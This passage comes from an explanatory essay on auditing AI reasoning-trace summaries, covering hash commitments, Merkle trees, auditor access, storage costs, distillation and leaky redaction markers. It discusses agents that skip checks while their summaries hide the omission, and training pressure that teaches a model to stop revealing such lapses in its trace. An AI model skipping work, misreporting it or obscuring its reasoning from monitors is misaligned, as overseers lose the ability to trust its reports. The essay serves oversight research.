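The same subtraction works for secrets. A company could hide one of 20 names in a test document and let an attacker question the model about it. If the attacker identified the name 5% of the time from the answers alone and 30% of the time from the answers and summaries together, the gain would be 25 percentage points.

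### A fingerprint for the trace

An auditor who compares a summary with its trace has to know that the company hasn't altered the trace since releasing the summary. To make this checkable, the company would send the customer a cryptographic hash of the trace along with the summary. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns any text into a 32-byte string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. If the company later changed even a comma in the trace, its hash would no longer match the one the customer received.

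A plain hash can reveal a secret, though. Someone who knew all of line 2 except the password could try every combination of a bird's name and four digits. With 1,000 birds, there are 10 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeping the number secret until the audit.

Cryptographers call the result a commitment. It has to be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing useful about the text, and binding, meaning the company can't swap in another text later. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), which proposes a way to verify AI companies' bills, relies on such commitments.

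A Merkle tree lets the company reveal part of a trace and prove that part belongs to the whole. The company hashes each line with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. To prove that a line belongs to a trace of 1,024 lines, it reveals the line, the random number and ten other hashes, which take up only 320 bytes. If the pharmacy disputed its summary, the company could show it lines 5 to 8 without revealing the password in line 2.

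Researchers have designed several such systems for AI services, mainly to catch overbilling or the secret use of a different model. *CoIn* (2025) uses a Merkle tree to let an auditor check the number of hidden reasoning tokens without reading them. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the company publishes its commitment before the checker picks random positions to inspect, so it can't prepare only the parts the checker will see.

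A fingerprint shows only that a trace hasn't changed since it was fingerprinted. A company could have a second model write a tidier trace, fingerprint that one and show it to auditors. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces* acknowledges a similar limit, because its commitment doesn't prove that the revealed data came from processing the customer's request. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) adds that these methods need the company's cooperation and are weak at detecting padding. Even if the trace is genuine, somebody still has to read it to check whether the summary is accurate, and the trace itself may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning.

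### Who sees what

The procedure gives different readers different amounts of the record.

| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | Results on both measures, and the number of gaps of each type |
| The customer | The answer, the summary with its gaps marked, and the fingerprint |
| An auditor | Random traces with their summaries and redaction logs, and any trace behind a summary that a customer disputes |
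| Specialist researchers | The model's internal workings as well |

Letting a customer refer a disputed summary to an auditor would be a modest substitute for an appeal. The auditor would need a deadline and enough staff, or it could develop a backlog like the American appeals panel's.

Existing proposals support parts of this arrangement. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want qualified outsiders to have access to raw traces and relevant details of a model's design. They propose that companies report five indicators, including how readable the traces are and how often monitors miss harmful behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not individually reported all five, but each had been reported by at least one company. None of the indicators measures whether the summaries match the traces.

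*TRUST* (2025) suggests protecting companies during an audit by mixing their traces to hide where each came from, then dividing the traces into segments for software, language models and people to check separately. This could work for finding a faulty calculation, but it suits summaries less well, because an auditor who saw only line 8 of the pharmacy trace would not know that the skipped check concerned 12 missing prescriptions. The Justice Department's reviewers faced the same difficulty when they had to assess each Epstein document on its own.

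### Cost

Storing the text would be cheap. A trace of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so ten million traces a day would fill 12 terabytes in a month, which fits on one or two large hard drives. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for auditing AI services, stores a more detailed record of about one kilobyte per token. At the same volume, these records would take up 100 terabytes a day, but the company could delete each one after a set period if nobody asked for an audit.

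Checking costs more than storage because a second model has to read every trace. A company could begin by checking subjects such as medicine, where a missing warning does the most harm. The stored traces would also contain passwords and patients' details, which makes them a target for thieves. That is a good reason to delete most of them after a few weeks and keep only the auditors' sample longer.

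### Distillation

Fuller summaries might help rivals copy a model, but omissions that mislead customers may do little to prevent it. Javaheri and colleagues found that Claude's summaries were the most concise of the three companies' and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose. Yet after reinforcement learning, models trained on either set of summaries did about as well as models trained on the full traces. If this holds beyond mathematics and small models, a summary that disclosed a skipped check would give rivals little they couldn't already get.

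*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting traces to keep them informative but make them harder to learn from. Its experiments train student models by imitation alone, so they don't show whether the protection would still work if the students were also trained with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that it could, because a rival should be able to rebuild a rough trace from a text with the same information.

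They are more positive about restrictions on particular subjects. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, and reportedly stopped a rival's attempt to copy its cybersecurity skills. A company could likewise withhold summaries on a few dangerous subjects, mark each omission, and leave the other summaries intact.

### Gaps that reveal something

A marker that reads "password withheld" confirms that the model has seen a password. An attacker could ask about a dangerous chemical and learn from a marker whether the model had worked out how to make it. Using fixed-length markers of a few broad types would limit how much they reveal. If a summary can contain either no marker or one of four types, the marker or its absence reveals at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. An attacker can still learn more by asking repeatedly.

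If even the existence of a gap is sensitive, the company could follow the logic of the Glomar response and put the same notice on every summary about that subject, whether or not it had withheld anything. This protects the secret, but honest readers also learn nothing from the notice, so the company should use it rarely and record each use in the log.

### Pressure on the model's reasoning

The most serious objection is that better summaries could make the traces worse. If a summary reveals that the agent skipped a check, customers will complain. The company should then train the agent to do the check, but might instead, perhaps by accident, train it to stop writing "Skip it" in the trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that even indirect pressure can reshape a model's reasoning in this way.

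A company can reduce the risk by keeping customers' complaints about summaries, and the scores on both measures, out of the reasoning model's training. It can still use them to improve the summariser. Rewarding the agent for finishing its checks is safer than penalising it for admitting that it didn't finish them, although the reward may also change what it writes.

The damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training method that substantially restored the usefulness of traces in models that had lost it, without feedback from a monitor. But someone has to notice the loss first, and accurate summaries of sanitised traces won't reveal it. An auditor would need to see the company's training records as well as its traces.
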